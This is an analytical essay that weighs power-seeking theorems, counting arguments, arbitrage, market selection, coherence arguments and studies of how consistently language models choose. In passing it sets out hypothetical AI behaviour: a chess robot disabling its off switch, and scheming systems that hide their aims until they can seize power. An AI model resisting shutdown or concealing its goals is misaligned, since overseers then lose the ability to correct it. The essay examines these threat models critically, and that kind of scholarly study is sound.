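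This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the theorem as a proof of catastrophe. A system that resists shutdown would still be a serious problem, though, because people could not easily correct its mistakes. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that results about convergence are more likely to predict what agents do when those agents could gain absolute or nearly absolute power. One reason is that the drawbacks of pursuing a small gain in power can easily outweigh the benefits, while an agent with nearly absolute power could bring about almost anything, including its own shutdown.

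Thorstad's second objection is that developers could easily remove the threat, at least as the theorem describes it. He imagines replacing the off state with Dreamland, a large region that an agent can enter but never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If ten such end states replace Off in the corridor example, there are thirteen end states in total. If their rewards all differ, the best one is in Dreamland in 10 cases out of 13. Most goals then favour entering Dreamland, by the same reasoning that made most goals favour the corridor.

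Defenders of the theorem could accept this, but then giving every AI system a Dreamland would be an easy way to remove the danger. Or they could reply that a sophisticated agent would hardly care which sheep it counted, and would treat all ten states much like one. Thorstad sympathizes with this reply, but he points out that it abandons the argument from counting states. If ten states can amount to one, we can infer little about how many agents would avoid Off from the fact that it is a single state.

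The reply seems right, and it suggests a better argument for the original conclusion. The three rooms might differ in ways that matter to many goals, such as how much energy or computing time they contain, while the differences between ten ways of counting sheep matter to almost none. This argument is close to Bostrom's informal case for resources, and it depends on what goals are likely to be about rather than on the number of states.

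The third objection is that counting shuffles treats an agent's values as if they were assigned at random. Thorstad considers whether to help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and gives these outcomes values of 1, −100, −150 and −500. Helping her is best in only 6 of the 24 ways of shuffling those values, the same as for Off. No one would conclude that he has a three in four chance of committing a crime, because his genes and upbringing did not produce his values at random. Nor would adding more crimes to the list make him more dangerous. Similarly, if an AI system ranks shutdown above harming people, that need not be by chance.

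*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), an earlier version of the paper, argued that people want to know what will happen given the choices developers make, whereas the theorems describe what would happen if nobody exercised any judgement. Turner and colleagues had partly conceded this, noting that some orders of the rewards may be more likely than others because designers try to specify good rewards. They added that it may still be hard to find rewards that don't encourage bad behaviour.

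The example of the old lady suits Thorstad's argument because long experience shows that most people don't rob pedestrians. Experience with AI training is much shorter and more mixed. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in places with plenty of keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. He expects systems trained on a much wider range of situations to make fewer mistakes of this kind. He may be right, but this is a prediction about training, and the theorems can't support or refute it. The agent's mistake also came from something its training had encouraged, since it needed keys to open chests, so a random shuffle would be a poor model of it.

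### Counting goals and counting plans

The theorems belong to a wider family of counting arguments. In the pattern that *counting arguments in ai safety* describes, some process draws from a space with many more Xs than Ys, so one should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* argues against an argument of this form about scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims until it can gain power. Schemers could have an enormous variety of aims, while a system that doesn't scheme must have benign ones, so training may seem more likely to produce a schemer.

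The essay compares this with an argument about neural networks in general. Trained networks mostly do well on new data, even though far more of the settings that fit a large network's training data would fail on new data than succeed. Counting settings gives the wrong prediction because training doesn't pick them evenly. This is strong evidence against trusting a count that weights all goals equally, though it leaves open whether training favours benign ones.

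Some researchers count plans instead of goals. They argue that a plan picked at random from all those that would achieve something extraordinarily hard, such as copying a human brain into a computer, would very probably kill everyone if carried out. On this view the danger comes from the task, whatever the AI system is like. In 2026 Turner called this idea success-conditioned convergence, to distinguish it from instrumental convergence, because it concerns the plans that succeed at one given goal.

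Turner argued that neither kind of convergence follows from facts about the world alone. The world determines which plans are possible and how often each would work. Suppose the most effective plan works 90 percent of the time and the best safe plan 70 percent. That 20-point gap is a fact about the world, but whether an AI system would accept the lower odds for the sake of safety depends on how it chooses. Supposing that it picks plans at random, or is more likely to pick shorter ones, already assumes something about how it chooses. Turner's own theorems need such assumptions too. They apply to retargetable agents, not to an agent that always goes to the ghost. He has also come to agree with a critic who told him that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided.

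One reply to Turner used an analogy from physics. Two equal containers of gas are connected by an open door, and someone is about to close it. Very few of the possible arrangements of the particles put more than 55 percent of them on the left, fewer than one in a billion billion even with only 10,000 particles. This rarity is a good explanation for why the person will fail to trap 55 percent on the left, even though a device that tracked every particle and opened and shut the door at the right moments could do it. Similarly, Turner needs to show more than that an AI system could in principle choose safe plans. The reply left open whether AI resembles the gas in this respect.

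That is the right standard, but a count over plans does not yet meet it. Physicists trust the count for gases because collisions mix the particles thoroughly and measurements agree with the predictions. AI developers reward some behaviour and discourage other behaviour, so training is more like the device that sorts particles at the door. Training sorts imperfectly, though, and sometimes by the wrong feature, as in *CoinRun*. Experiments on trained systems are needed to find out how well it sorts.

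## Arbitrage, where mistakes are punished

Competition among traders, like training, selects some kinds of behaviour over others. Economists deduced the price of one kind of currency contract from little more than the premise that traders will take a risk-free profit, and for years before 2008 the actual price stayed within a few hundredths of a percent of the prediction. It stayed that close because of arbitrage, which means buying something and simultaneously selling the same thing, or its equivalent, for more.

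### Two ways to lend dollars

Suppose a euro costs $1.10 today, and one-year interest rates are 5 percent in dollars and 3 percent in euros. Someone with $1.10 can lend it and have $1.155 in a year. She can also change it into one euro, lend that, and have 1.03 euros. She doesn't know what a euro will be worth by then, but she can remove the uncertainty with a forward contract, which is an agreement made today to exchange currencies later at a fixed rate. Both routes now turn $1.10 into a known number of dollars in a year, so both should produce the same number. The forward rate must therefore be 1.155 / 1.03, or about 1.121 dollars per euro. In general,

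F = S × (1 + d) / (1 + e)

where F is the forward rate, S is today's exchange rate (the spot rate), and d and e are the interest rates in dollars and euros. Economists call this covered interest parity, because the forward contract covers the lender against changes in the exchange rate. The formula contains no forecast of where the euro is heading.

If a bank quotes a forward rate of 1.13, a trader with no money of her own can take four steps:

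1. She borrows $1,100,000 for a year and will owe $1,155,000.
2. She changes the dollars into 1,000,000 euros and lends them, so she will receive 1,030,000 euros.
3. She agrees today to sell those euros in a year at 1.13, for $1,163,900.
4. When the year is up she repays her loan and keeps $8,900.

If the bank quotes 1.11 instead, she borrows euros, lends dollars and makes $11,700. Neither direction pays only when the rate is about 1.121.

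A bank that kept quoting 1.13 would lose money to every trader who noticed, until it changed the quote or failed. This is an example of enforcement, meaning any process that penalizes or removes agents that depart from the predicted behaviour. The only psychological assumption is that a few traders prefer more money to less and can do the arithmetic. Everyone else can be as careless as Becker's random shoppers. The deduction also needs auxiliary assumptions: that the trader can borrow at the market rate, that her own borrowers will repay her, and that the trade has no other costs.

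### What happened after 2007

Economists began testing the rule closely in the 1970s. According to Shin (2026), *A Three-Variable Benchmark for Post-GFC Covered Interest Parity Deviations*, Frenkel and Levich found then that trading costs used up much of the apparent profit, and later work with better data found that gaps were usually small and brief.

Du, Tepper and Verdelhan, in *Deviations from Covered Interest Rate Parity*, measured the gap for ten major currencies against the dollar. The gap is the interest rate on a direct dollar loan minus the rate a lender could earn by going through the foreign currency, so a negative number means the roundabout route paid more. The table gives averages for three-month loans in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

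| Currency | 2000–2006 | 2007–2009 | 2010–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro | 2.0 | −27.7 | −31.2 |
| Japanese yen | −1.3 | −13.8 | −24.6 |
| British pound | −5.8 | −34.1 | −10.9 |
| Danish krone | −1.5 | −63.1 | −59.7 |
| Australian dollar | −2.0 | 0.1 | 5.3 |
| Average of all ten | −1.9 | −20.8 | −20.4 |

In the worked example, a gap of −2 basis points would make the forward rate 1.1216 instead of 1.1214, and a gap of −20 would make it 1.1235. The figure of 1.1214 would still look accurate in both cases, but at the end of 2015 the five-year gap for the yen was close to −90 basis points, more than the difference between American and Japanese interest rates.

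These figures use Libor, the rate at which large banks lend to each other without collateral, so the gap might only reflect fear that some banks would default. Du and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with one-week loans secured by safe bonds. From 2009 to 2016, the gaps were similar, averaging −15 basis points for the euro and −26 for the yen. After subtracting most trading costs, the yen trade made money 93 percent of the time, with an average profit of 17 basis points in those cases.

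Their main explanation is that using a bank's balance sheet became expensive. After the financial crisis, regulators required banks to fund a minimum share of their assets with shareholders' money, however safe those assets were. Suppose banks must fund every $100 of assets with $3 of shareholders' money, and shareholders expect to earn 10 percent a year. A riskless $100 trade then has to earn about 30 cents a year to be worth making, but a trade that exploits a gap of 20 basis points earns only 20 cents. The gap keeps reopening because demand for swapping some currencies into dollars persistently exceeds demand for swapping them back.

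Du and colleagues blamed disturbing causes, as Ricardo's followers had, but they could test their explanation. Banks report their balance sheets at the end of each quarter. If reporting makes the trade costly, the gap on one-week contracts should widen exactly one week before the quarter ends, when new contracts start to appear in the report, and the gap on one-month contracts should widen one month before. Both gaps widened when predicted. Three-month contracts always appear in a quarterly report, and their gap showed no such pattern. This is strong evidence that regulation matters, although a rough measure of balance-sheet costs accounted for only about a third of the gaps.

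The gaps have lasted. Shin studied a related measure, comparing American government bonds with currency-hedged foreign ones, from 2008 to June 2025. Three public indicators account for about 64 percent of the variation around each series' own average, and for about half in years that Shin left out when fitting the model. The indicators are American financial conditions, the strength of the dollar, and the difference between long-term and short-term American interest rates. So the departures from parity are partly predictable, but someone who knew only the formula in 2006 could not have foreseen that the average gap would grow tenfold.

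### A company worth less than one of its parts

On March 2, 2000, the networking company 3Com sold the public about 5 percent of Palm, its handheld computer subsidiary. It planned to give the rest to its shareholders later that year, at roughly one and a half Palm shares for each 3Com share. A 3Com share should therefore have cost at least one and a half times as much as a Palm share. *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* (Lamont and Thaler, 2003) reports that Palm closed that day at $95.06 and 3Com at $81.81. At those prices, the rest of 3Com was worth minus $63 a share, or minus $22 billion in total, although it had a profitable business and more than $10 a share in cash and securities. Newspapers explained the anomaly the next morning, but it lasted 47 trading days.

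The obvious trade was to buy 3Com and sell Palm short, which means borrowing Palm shares, selling them, and returning them later. But few Palm shares were in circulation, and many of their owners couldn't or wouldn't lend them. Option prices in mid-March implied that holding a short position in Palm cost well over 100 percent a year. The anomaly shrank as short sellers gradually found more shares to borrow. Lamont and Thaler found the same pattern in six of the eighteen comparable cases between 1996 and 2000. Lamont himself made some money from gaps in option prices, though he and Thaler suspected that only small sums were available.

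They concluded that the people who bought Palm directly were irrational or badly informed. Cherkes, Jones and Spatt (2024) disagree in *A Solution to the Palm–3Com Spinoff Puzzles*. People who owned Palm shares directly could lend them out for as much as 60 percent a year, but 3Com couldn't lend the shares it held. If a Palm share cost $100 and its owner could expect $28 in lending fees before the spin-off, the same share inside 3Com was worth only $72. After allowing for these fees and the chance that the spin-off would fall through, Cherkes and colleagues find that the rest of 3Com always had a positive value.

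This explains the prices, but not why all the buyers were willing to pay them. When a short seller borrows a share, she sells it to somebody else, so someone always holds Palm without collecting a fee. Cherkes and colleagues suggest that these holders doubted the spin-off would happen. But two weeks after the sale, an investor could use options to build the equivalent of a Palm share for 23 percent less than the share itself, and that saving didn't depend on the spin-off. Lamont and Thaler seem right that some buyers were making a mistake.

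Both accounts imply that there was little safe profit available, so the prediction that traders won't pass up easy money did well. The prediction that a share in Palm must cost the same however one buys it failed badly, because it also depended on short selling being cheap.

### Arbitrage with other people's money

Shleifer and Vishny had already explained in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997) how a price can stay wrong even when specialists know it is wrong. They imagine identical contracts on German government bonds trading at 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys in London, sells in Frankfurt and pays 6,500 marks in deposits. If the Frankfurt price then rises to 250,000, she has to pay another 5,000 marks at once, even though the two prices must eventually meet. If she doesn't have the money, she has to close her position at a loss.

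Most specialists invest other people's money, which makes this worse. Their clients can't judge the strategy, so when it loses money, they reasonably suspect incompetence and take their money out. In one of Shleifer and Vishny's numerical examples, an asset worth 1 trades at 0.90 because other investors are too pessimistic, and specialists have put their entire fund of 0.20 into it. If the pessimism deepens, losses and withdrawals reduce the fund to about 0.16. The specialists have to sell some of the asset when it is most underpriced, and the price falls to 0.76.

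Milton Friedman argued that speculators who push prices away from their true values must lose money on average, so they can't do it for long. Shleifer and Vishny accept that specialists make money on average and usually bring prices closer to true values, but they argue that arbitrage is least effective when prices are furthest from those values.

### Do markets remove everyone who fails to maximize?

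Some economists have made a much bolder claim for enforcement. In 1950 Armen Alchian argued that markets keep firms that make profits and remove firms that make losses, whatever reasoning or luck produced the result. In 1953 Friedman inferred that economists can treat the surviving firms as profit maximizers. But Alchian had claimed less, as Blume and Easley (2007) show in *Market Competition and Selection*. He compared competition to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if all the runners are loafing.

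Selection may not even favour the firms that maximize profit. Blume and Easley describe a 1999 model by Dutta and Radner in which a firm maximizes the expected value of its dividends, counting later ones for less. Such a firm keeps limited reserves and pays out the rest, so a run of losses eventually bankrupts it. Firms that hold back more money have a chance of lasting for ever. Eventually, nearly all the survivors are firms that put survival ahead of their owners' returns. Because the market has removed the firms that pursued profit most faithfully, someone who saw only the survivors might wrongly conclude that pursuing profit leads firms to protect themselves.

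Among investors, the argument depends on how much mistaken traders earn. In *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (1991), De Long, Shleifer and colleagues modelled traders who misjudge how much returns vary. Those who underestimate the risk take too much of it, and can earn higher expected returns than rational investors. De Long and colleagues argued that such traders could have a high probability of ending up with a large share of all wealth.

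Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, replied that a high expected return doesn't ensure survival. Take an investment that either gains 80 percent or loses 50 percent each year, with equal probability. Its expected return is 15 percent a year, but one good year and one bad year turn $100 into $90. If many investors each start with $100, their average wealth after twenty years is over $1,600 because a few have been very lucky, but the typical investor has about $35. With any fixed number of investors, even the luckiest eventually lose nearly everything. The 1991 model also took prices as given, so rational traders had no chance to profit from the others' errors.

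When traders can bet against mistaken beliefs, selection can be strong. Suppose two traders with equal wealth bet repeatedly on a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. One knows this and the other thinks the coin is fair, and each divides her money between heads and tails according to her beliefs. Every head multiplies the first trader's wealth relative to the second's by 0.6/0.5, and every tail by 0.4/0.5. After 60 heads and 40 tails, the first trader is about seven and a half times as rich as the second. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) proves a general result for complete markets, where traders can bet on every eventuality. In the long run, only beliefs and patience determine who survives. Patience matters because savings compound. Knowing the coin's bias makes wealth grow about 2 percent faster per toss, so a mistaken trader who saved enough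 to make hers grow 3 percent faster per toss would still end up richer.

If markets are incomplete, traders can win because of their mistakes. In an example from Blume and Easley's 2008 survey, two people save by buying the only available asset. One correctly expects it to double her money each period, while the other wrongly expects it to triple and therefore saves more. The accurate trader starts with half of their joint wealth and has less than 2 percent of it ten periods later. She would win if she could bet that the asset won't triple, but nobody offers that bet.

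Before 2008, currency dealers faced banks that could borrow cheaply, trade at little cost and expand their balance sheets almost freely. Someone with capital profited from every departure from covered interest parity, which kept the forward rate close to parity. But most mistakes outside finance are hard to bet against. No one can make a riskless profit from the errors of a random shopper, for instance. Likewise, the argument that others could drain money from an AI system with inconsistent preferences assumes that somebody is in a position to do so.

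## The argument that capable AI will have coherent preferences

Many arguments that AI systems will seek power rely on the premise that capable systems will have coherent preferences, meaning preferences so consistent that an observer can describe the system as maximizing expected utility. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, disables its off switch because that plan has the highest expected utility. If the robot's preferences shifted with the wording of each question, it would have no fixed utilities to add up, and nobody could work out what it would do about the switch. The main argument for the premise is that a system without coherent preferences will sometimes make trades that leave it worse off, and that a capable system wouldn't do that.

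### A cent per trade

Suppose an AI system manages a small company's data storage. It prefers supplier B to supplier A, C to B, and A to C, in each case strongly enough to pay a cent to switch. It starts with A and $10. It pays a cent to move to B, another to move to C and a third to move back to A, so it now has its original supplier and $9.97. If someone keeps offering the same switches, after 999 trades the system will have A and one cent, although it preferred the new supplier each time it switched. Philosophers call this a money pump. A system that ranked C above B and B above A would pay two cents to reach C and then stop.

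A money pump can also exploit choices about risk. Suppose the system prefers a red van to a blue one, and holds a ticket that wins a red van if a coin lands heads and a bicycle if it lands tails. Suppose it would still rather have the same ticket with a blue van in place of the red one, and pays a cent to swap. If the coin lands heads, it pays another cent to exchange the blue van for a red one. Either way, it ends up with the prize its original ticket would have won, but it has lost two cents if the coin landed heads and one cent if it landed tails.

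In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about preferences between lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. It uses four assumptions, or axioms.

| Axiom | What it requires | Preferences that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent | A job in Oslo and a job in Rome seem neither better nor worse than each other, and a small pay rise in Oslo doesn't settle it |
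| Transitivity | An agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z | The circle of three suppliers |
| Independence | An agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, if the rest of the lottery is the same | The tickets for a red or blue van |
| Continuity | If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse | Paying a cent to avoid any chance of a disaster, however small |

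The theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility under some utility function. If we set the utility of the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1, then an outcome Y has a utility of 0.7 when the agent is indifferent between Y and a 70 percent chance of the best outcome (with the worst outcome otherwise). A coin flip between Y and the worst outcome then has an expected utility of 0.35, so the agent must prefer a 40 percent chance of the best outcome to that coin flip.

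The theorem isn't about losing money, but writers on AI combine it with money pumps. They argue that if an agent violates an axiom, someone could lead it into a sure loss, and that capable AI systems will not accept sure losses. They conclude that these systems will satisfy the axioms and, by the theorem, maximize expected utility.

### Agents that can't compare everything

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, objected that no theorem shows agents must maximize expected utility to avoid such losses. He traced the mistake to another 2007 paper by Omohundro, which claimed to derive the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from a lack of vulnerabilities but overlooked the completeness axiom.

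Thornley gives the example of a woman who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her take the egg. If she still can't choose, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete. If she owns the egg and the dollar, she might swap them for the album and then swap the album for the egg alone, since neither trade goes against her preferences, and end up a dollar poorer with nothing to show for it.

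But her preferences don't require her to make either trade. Thornley suggests that she never choose anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg and the dollar, she will refuse the egg alone. If she knows what trades are coming, can plan ahead and has no circular preferences, this rule protects her from every money pump that exploits incompleteness, and it never makes her act against a preference. This also weakens the case for the other three axioms, because the careful money-pump arguments that the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published for them in 2022 all assume completeness.

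A gap like this could change what the chess robot does. Disabling the switch raised its expected total from 90 games to 95, but if the robot had a preferential gap between playing undisturbed and leaving its owner in control, those five extra games might not make it prefer disabling the switch.

A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Thornley's title is wrong and that he needed a more compelling case against completeness. The dispute over the title is mostly about words, but Thornley's rule does give some support to defenders of the coherence argument. Once the woman has swapped the egg and the dollar for the album, she refuses the egg, just as she would if she had preferred the album all along. Someone who saw only those trades could describe her as maximizing expected utility, but couldn't have predicted the first swap. Forecasting how an AI will respond to an off switch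 requires that kind of prediction.

Continuity causes a smaller problem. Bales (2025) points out in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that nobody has found a money pump that guarantees a loss for agents who violate continuity. An agent that pays a cent to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk of disaster, and would pay the same cent to avoid a risk a thousand times smaller, is behaving oddly, but it does get a lower risk for its money.

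### Any behaviour fits some utility function

Rohin Shah raised a different objection in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018). Even if the storage system maximizes expected utility, its utility function might assign 1 to the exact history in which it goes from A to B to C and back to A, paying a cent each time, and 0 to every other history. Losing its money this way would then maximize its utility. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the more general point that whatever an agent does, some utility function ranks that history above all others. So if we know only that a system maximizes expected utility, we can't infer anything about what it will do.

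The axioms restrict behaviour only once we restrict what the preferences can be about. If the system cares only about which supplier it has and how much money is left, then paying to switch suppliers until it is back with the first one is a mistake. Turner found the same dependence in his theorems. His result that staying switched on is best for most goals no longer held when the goals ranked complete records of what the agent did and saw.

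*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also defended a connection, though one weaker than strict implication. By "goal-directed" she meant consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

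Training could provide such a force. If developers grade a system on where it ends up, one that wanders in circles will score lower than one that goes straight to the destination, so training will tend to remove a preference for circling. This is a good reply to Shah's example, and developers do train many systems on results, such as whether a program runs. But the reply depends on an auxiliary assumption about how people build AI, namely that developers reward outcomes, and the theorem adds little to it.

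### What would penalize incoherent choices

Capable systems will avoid losses from money pumps only if incoherence disadvantages them or their developers. Bales doubts that it always will, because avoiding every possible money pump has fewer benefits and more drawbacks than it seems to.

In the money pump argument, adversaries put pressure on agents to have coherent preferences by exploiting those that don't. To drain the storage system's account, an adversary has to discover its circular preferences, control the three contracts and get it to keep trading. Its owner could stop the losses by limiting it to one switch a month, without changing its preferences. Adversaries also have easier methods. Bales notes that fraudsters lie to their victims, and that investors profit from knowing more than the people they trade with. Both methods work just as well on an agent that satisfies all four axioms.

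Commercial competition penalizes products that serve customers badly, so it penalizes some incoherence, especially as people let AI agents spend money on their behalf. But companies can survive competition despite a good deal of incoherence. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol sit on a board that decides by majority vote. Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y; Bob ranks them X, Y, Z; and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Many companies in highly competitive markets have boards that decide by majority vote, so presumably these cycles seldom do much harm, or voting has advantages that make up for it.

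Training acts on AI systems far more directly, but it penalizes low scores on the tasks that developers choose. Contradictory answers to different users may never affect a score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) even describes a training method that drops the requirement of transitivity so that it can accommodate the circular preferences of a whole population. The survey found no study that had tested the resulting models for consistent choice.

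Developers could also train for coherence on purpose. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), the economist Isaiah Andrews proposed adapting a test that economists have long used on human shoppers: give a model a budget and a list of prices, ask it what to buy, and check whether any utility function could explain its choices at different prices. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes penalizing models for stating probabilities that a gambler could exploit. It predicts that training on logical patterns up to a certain level of complexity would make a model consistent on new examples of those patterns, but not on more complex ones. If that is right, even training deliberately for coherence would produce it only over a limited range.

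Omohundro expected AI systems to repair their own inconsistencies, but Bales gives a reason why one might not. Suppose the storage system designs a successor that ranks C above B and B above A. The successor will pay to move from A to C, but the original prefers A to C, so by its preferences the successor is paying for something worse. Limited computation is another obstacle, because calculating expected utility over a detailed description of the world is too hard for any real machine. Bales's conclusion is much weaker than the original argument's, but more believable: pressure towards competence would probably make systems somewhat more like expected-utility maximizers, especially in situations they often meet.

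### How consistently language models choose

Researchers can now measure some of this directly. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed pairs of them to 18 open and 5 proprietary language models, and asked which of the two the model would prefer. They swapped the order of the options and repeated the questions, then fitted a utility to each outcome. Their formula allows for noise:

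P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility and σ² is the variance of that utility across answers. Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the first 84 percent of the time.

The largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1 percent of randomly chosen triples of outcomes. A model that settled each pair by flipping a coin would have them in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. A single utility function also fit the models' preferences steadily better as models got bigger. Mazeika and colleagues then tested gambles, for example by comparing a model's utility for a 50 percent chance of $100 with the average of its utilities for $100 and for nothing. The two figures were closer in larger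 models.

These results are evidence that consistency grows with capability, and it grew without anyone running money pumps on the models. But it need not come from avoiding losses. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the rankings of larger models resemble one another, which they attribute to overlapping training text. A model that learned from this text what people generally regard as better and worse would give consistent answers, just as it gives correct answers about geography because it learned those from text.

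The models also had nothing at stake when they answered. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, each model chose between 900 pairs of Quora-style questions and had to answer the ones it picked. More capable models again produced fewer circles (a correlation of −0.67). But several models strongly favoured whichever option came first, or whichever came second. When Wang and colleagues left those models out, the correlation for the questions was −0.60. For a set of professional tasks it was only −0.25, which could easily be chance. They argue that choosing by position is incoherent whatever its cause, which is fair, since a trader could exploit it by controlling the order of the offers. Still, part of the trend may come from weaker models' habit of choosing by position.

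Even models that rarely have cyclic preferences can be sensitive to how choices are presented. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investment portfolios described by expected return and risk. The models consistently rejected portfolios that were worse on both counts, and their transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 to 1.000. But adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than one of the original two changed how strongly the models preferred one of those two over the other. On an index where 1 means the addition makes no difference, scores ranged from 0.122 to 0.920. Most of these shifts would change a choice only when the model was nearly indifferent, so they would seldom cost its owner much.

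Buchanan and Foster also showed that training can directly set a model's preferences. They trained a small Llama model toward a risk aversion of 0.0045 on their scale and measured 0.00456 on portfolios it hadn't seen. Training made the model much better at treating identical portfolios alike, but its transitivity score fell slightly, from 0.994 to 0.958.

The remaining circles may not be random errors. If a model has a single ranking with ordinary noise, and it picks A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 80 percent of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80 percent of the time. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this condition on seven open models, using two factual tasks, jokes and moral dilemmas. In nearly every case, the models violated the condition more often than noise could explain. When a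 runaway car had to hit someone, one model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the answers better than one ranking did. On this account, a model resembles Alice, Bob and Carol's board, with a different member answering each time. For the moral dilemmas, it took the equivalent of almost five rankings to describe one model's answers, about two and a half to describe people's, and only one to describe those of Gemma 4 31B, the second-largest model tested. But Gemma's answers about the jokes took about three, so size alone doesn't determine the number of rankings.

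Consistent rankings also don't guarantee consistent amounts. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), Ford, Bahk and colleagues studied models that estimate how much a person would pay for things. Someone who would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a kettle should want $10 to accept the kettle instead of the lamp. The models' estimates were not consistent in this way, and Ford and colleagues concluded that no single utility function could summarize them faithfully.

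An agent that maximizes expected utility also needs consistent probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, how likely a stock's next-day return was to fall within various ranges. One model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges, but 0.8167 to the two combined. A gambler who bet on each range separately and against the combined range, with a third of a dollar on each bet, would make about 1.1 cents whatever happened, which makes this set of bets a Dutch book. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 percent of the amount staked for the most consistent model to 20 percent for the least consistent.

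More consistent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, so training for accuracy may improve coherence. But consistency was fragile. In the most consistent model, an irrelevant remark from the user, such as that they felt really optimistic, could multiply the guaranteed profit about tenfold. When Andrews and Sarkar asked that model all fourteen questions together, its inconsistencies almost disappeared, so it could evidently produce consistent probabilities but didn't do so when asked the questions separately.

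Currency traders could use arbitrage to profit from a bank's mispriced forward contract without knowing how the bank made decisions. Nobody can trade against the probabilities a chatbot states, so the profits that Andrews and Sarkar calculated only measure inconsistency. Training and competition reward AI systems for accuracy and usefulness, which only partly overlap with coherence. The argument for coherent AI is therefore closer to Friedman's claim that only profit-maximizing firms survive in markets, a claim much less secure than the deduction about currencies.

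### Whether the rankings guide behaviour

The argument for power-seeking assumes that AI systems act on their preferences, but a model could rank outcomes perfectly without doing so. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 percent of the time. This shows that the rankings carry over to a different style of question, but it is weak evidence that the models would act on them, because naming a painting takes no effort.

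Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work for outcomes they ranked highly. The rankings they fitted for seven models predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the entry won. The models ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Other models judged the entries without knowing which kind of outcome was at stake.

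The judges preferred the work done for the highly ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were probably not already doing their best for every acceptable cause, because urging them to try hard produced the preferred version 76.8 percent of the time. When the cause was plainly harmful, the judges preferred the work over work done for no stated cause only 40.5 percent of the time. The outcome a model is working toward can therefore affect the quality of its work, but the coherent rankings that Zhou and Ackerman had measured did not predict when it would.

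## Free riding, which people do less than theory predicted

Economists' assumptions about preferences have also turned out to be a poor guide to behaviour. People paid for shared benefits that economists, who assumed people were selfish, expected them to leave to others. Shared benefits, such as clean air or a pay rise won by a union, reach everyone in a group whether or not they helped to pay. Someone who enjoys the benefit and leaves the cost to others is a free rider.

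### Olson's argument

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people with a common interest won't necessarily act together to further it, even if each of them would gain. Many socialscientists had assumed that they would. Suppose a tariff would be worth $500 to each of 10,000 wheat farmers, and the campaign to get it costs $1 million. They would all be better off if each paid $100. But one farmer's $100 hardly changes the campaign's chances, and if the tariff passes, she benefits whether or not she paid. So she and the other farmers keep their money.

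Olson concluded that self-interested members of a large group will not pay unless somebody forces them to, or offers them something they can get only by paying, such as cheap insurance. He made an exception for small groups, where one member may gain enough to make it worth covering much of the cost alone, and friends can shame each other into helping.

Olson had some good evidence. No major modern state has managed to fund itself through voluntary gifts, however patriotic its citizens. When American workers voted in secret ballots under a 1947 law, more than 90 percent at first chose to make union membership compulsory, yet in many union branches fewer than 5 percent came to meetings. In a long survey, members of one machinists' union complained about poor attendance more than about anything else. Olson saw no inconsistency between their complaints and their absence, because each member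 wanted the others to go.

The National Farmers Organization, then new and small, was asking farmers to hold back crops to raise prices, but it had so far failed. Olson also wrote that if it ever succeeded without violence or individual rewards, that would tend to refute his theory.

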